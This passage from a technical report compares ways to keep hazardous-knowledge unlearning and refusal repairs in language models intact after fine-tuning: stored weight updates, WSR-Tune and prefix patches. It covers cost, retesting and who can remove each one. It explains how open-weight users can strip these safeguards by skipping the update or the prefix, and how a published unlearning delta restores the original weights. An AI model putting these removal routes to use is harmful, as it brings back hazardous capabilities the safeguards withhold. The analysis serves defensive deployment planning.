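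Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the numbers in the patch, but it changes how every layer responds to them. The main experiments don't test whether the patch still works after fine-tuning, so a provider should expect to retest it on each new version of the model and perhaps retrain it.

*A General Framework to Enhance Fine-Tuning-Based LLM Unlearning* describes GRUN, a similar option for unlearning. GRUN adds a module less than 0.05% the size of the model, with a gate that responds to prompts about the forgotten material and redirects their activations. The paper reports that this cuts training time by over 95% compared with the unlearning methods GRUN builds on.

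### What each option costs and who can remove it

Once an update has been computed and stored, adding it takes less compute than any other repair. K-FADE needed one H100 GPU to compute its update for Zephyr-7B, and the matrices it changed hold about 6.5% of the model's weights. Repairing a customer's version takes one addition for each weight in those matrices, whereas running unlearning again would mean more training for every customer.

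| Option | Cost at each update | What to retest | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored update | One addition per edited weight | Hazardous knowledge, the new skill, general ability | Anyone who can train the final weights |
| WSR-Tune | Refusal examples, a decomposition for each matrix, restricted training | Direct and disguised harmful requests, harmless requests, the new skill | Whoever runs the training, or anyone who trains the model later |
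| Prefix patch | Possibly a new patch, and slightly slower answers | Every risk the patch covers, and fluency | Whoever controls the model's input |

A company that hosts the model can do all of this because it runs the fine-tuning. It can freeze coefficients, add the stored update before the customer gets access, and put the patch in front of every prompt. The customer supplies data and receives answers but never holds the weights or the patch. A hostile customer could still try to find training data that defeats the repair. McKinney and colleagues tested training on the forget set, but not an attack designed around the later addition, so the provider has to test each finished model before releasing it.

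The user of an open-weight model decides whether to take any of these steps. Someone who wants harmful answers can fine-tune with ordinary software, skip the final addition and leave out the prefix. Removing a prefix is even easier than removing an edit, because it takes no training and leaves the original model intact.

An honest company that downloads the model could still use WSR-Tune or a prefix patch, and would benefit from both. A stored unlearning update is harder to share. Subtracting it from the unlearned weights gives back the original ones exactly:

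$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})=\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

A publisher that released the update so that honest users could reapply it would also give everyone the model with its hazardous knowledge restored.
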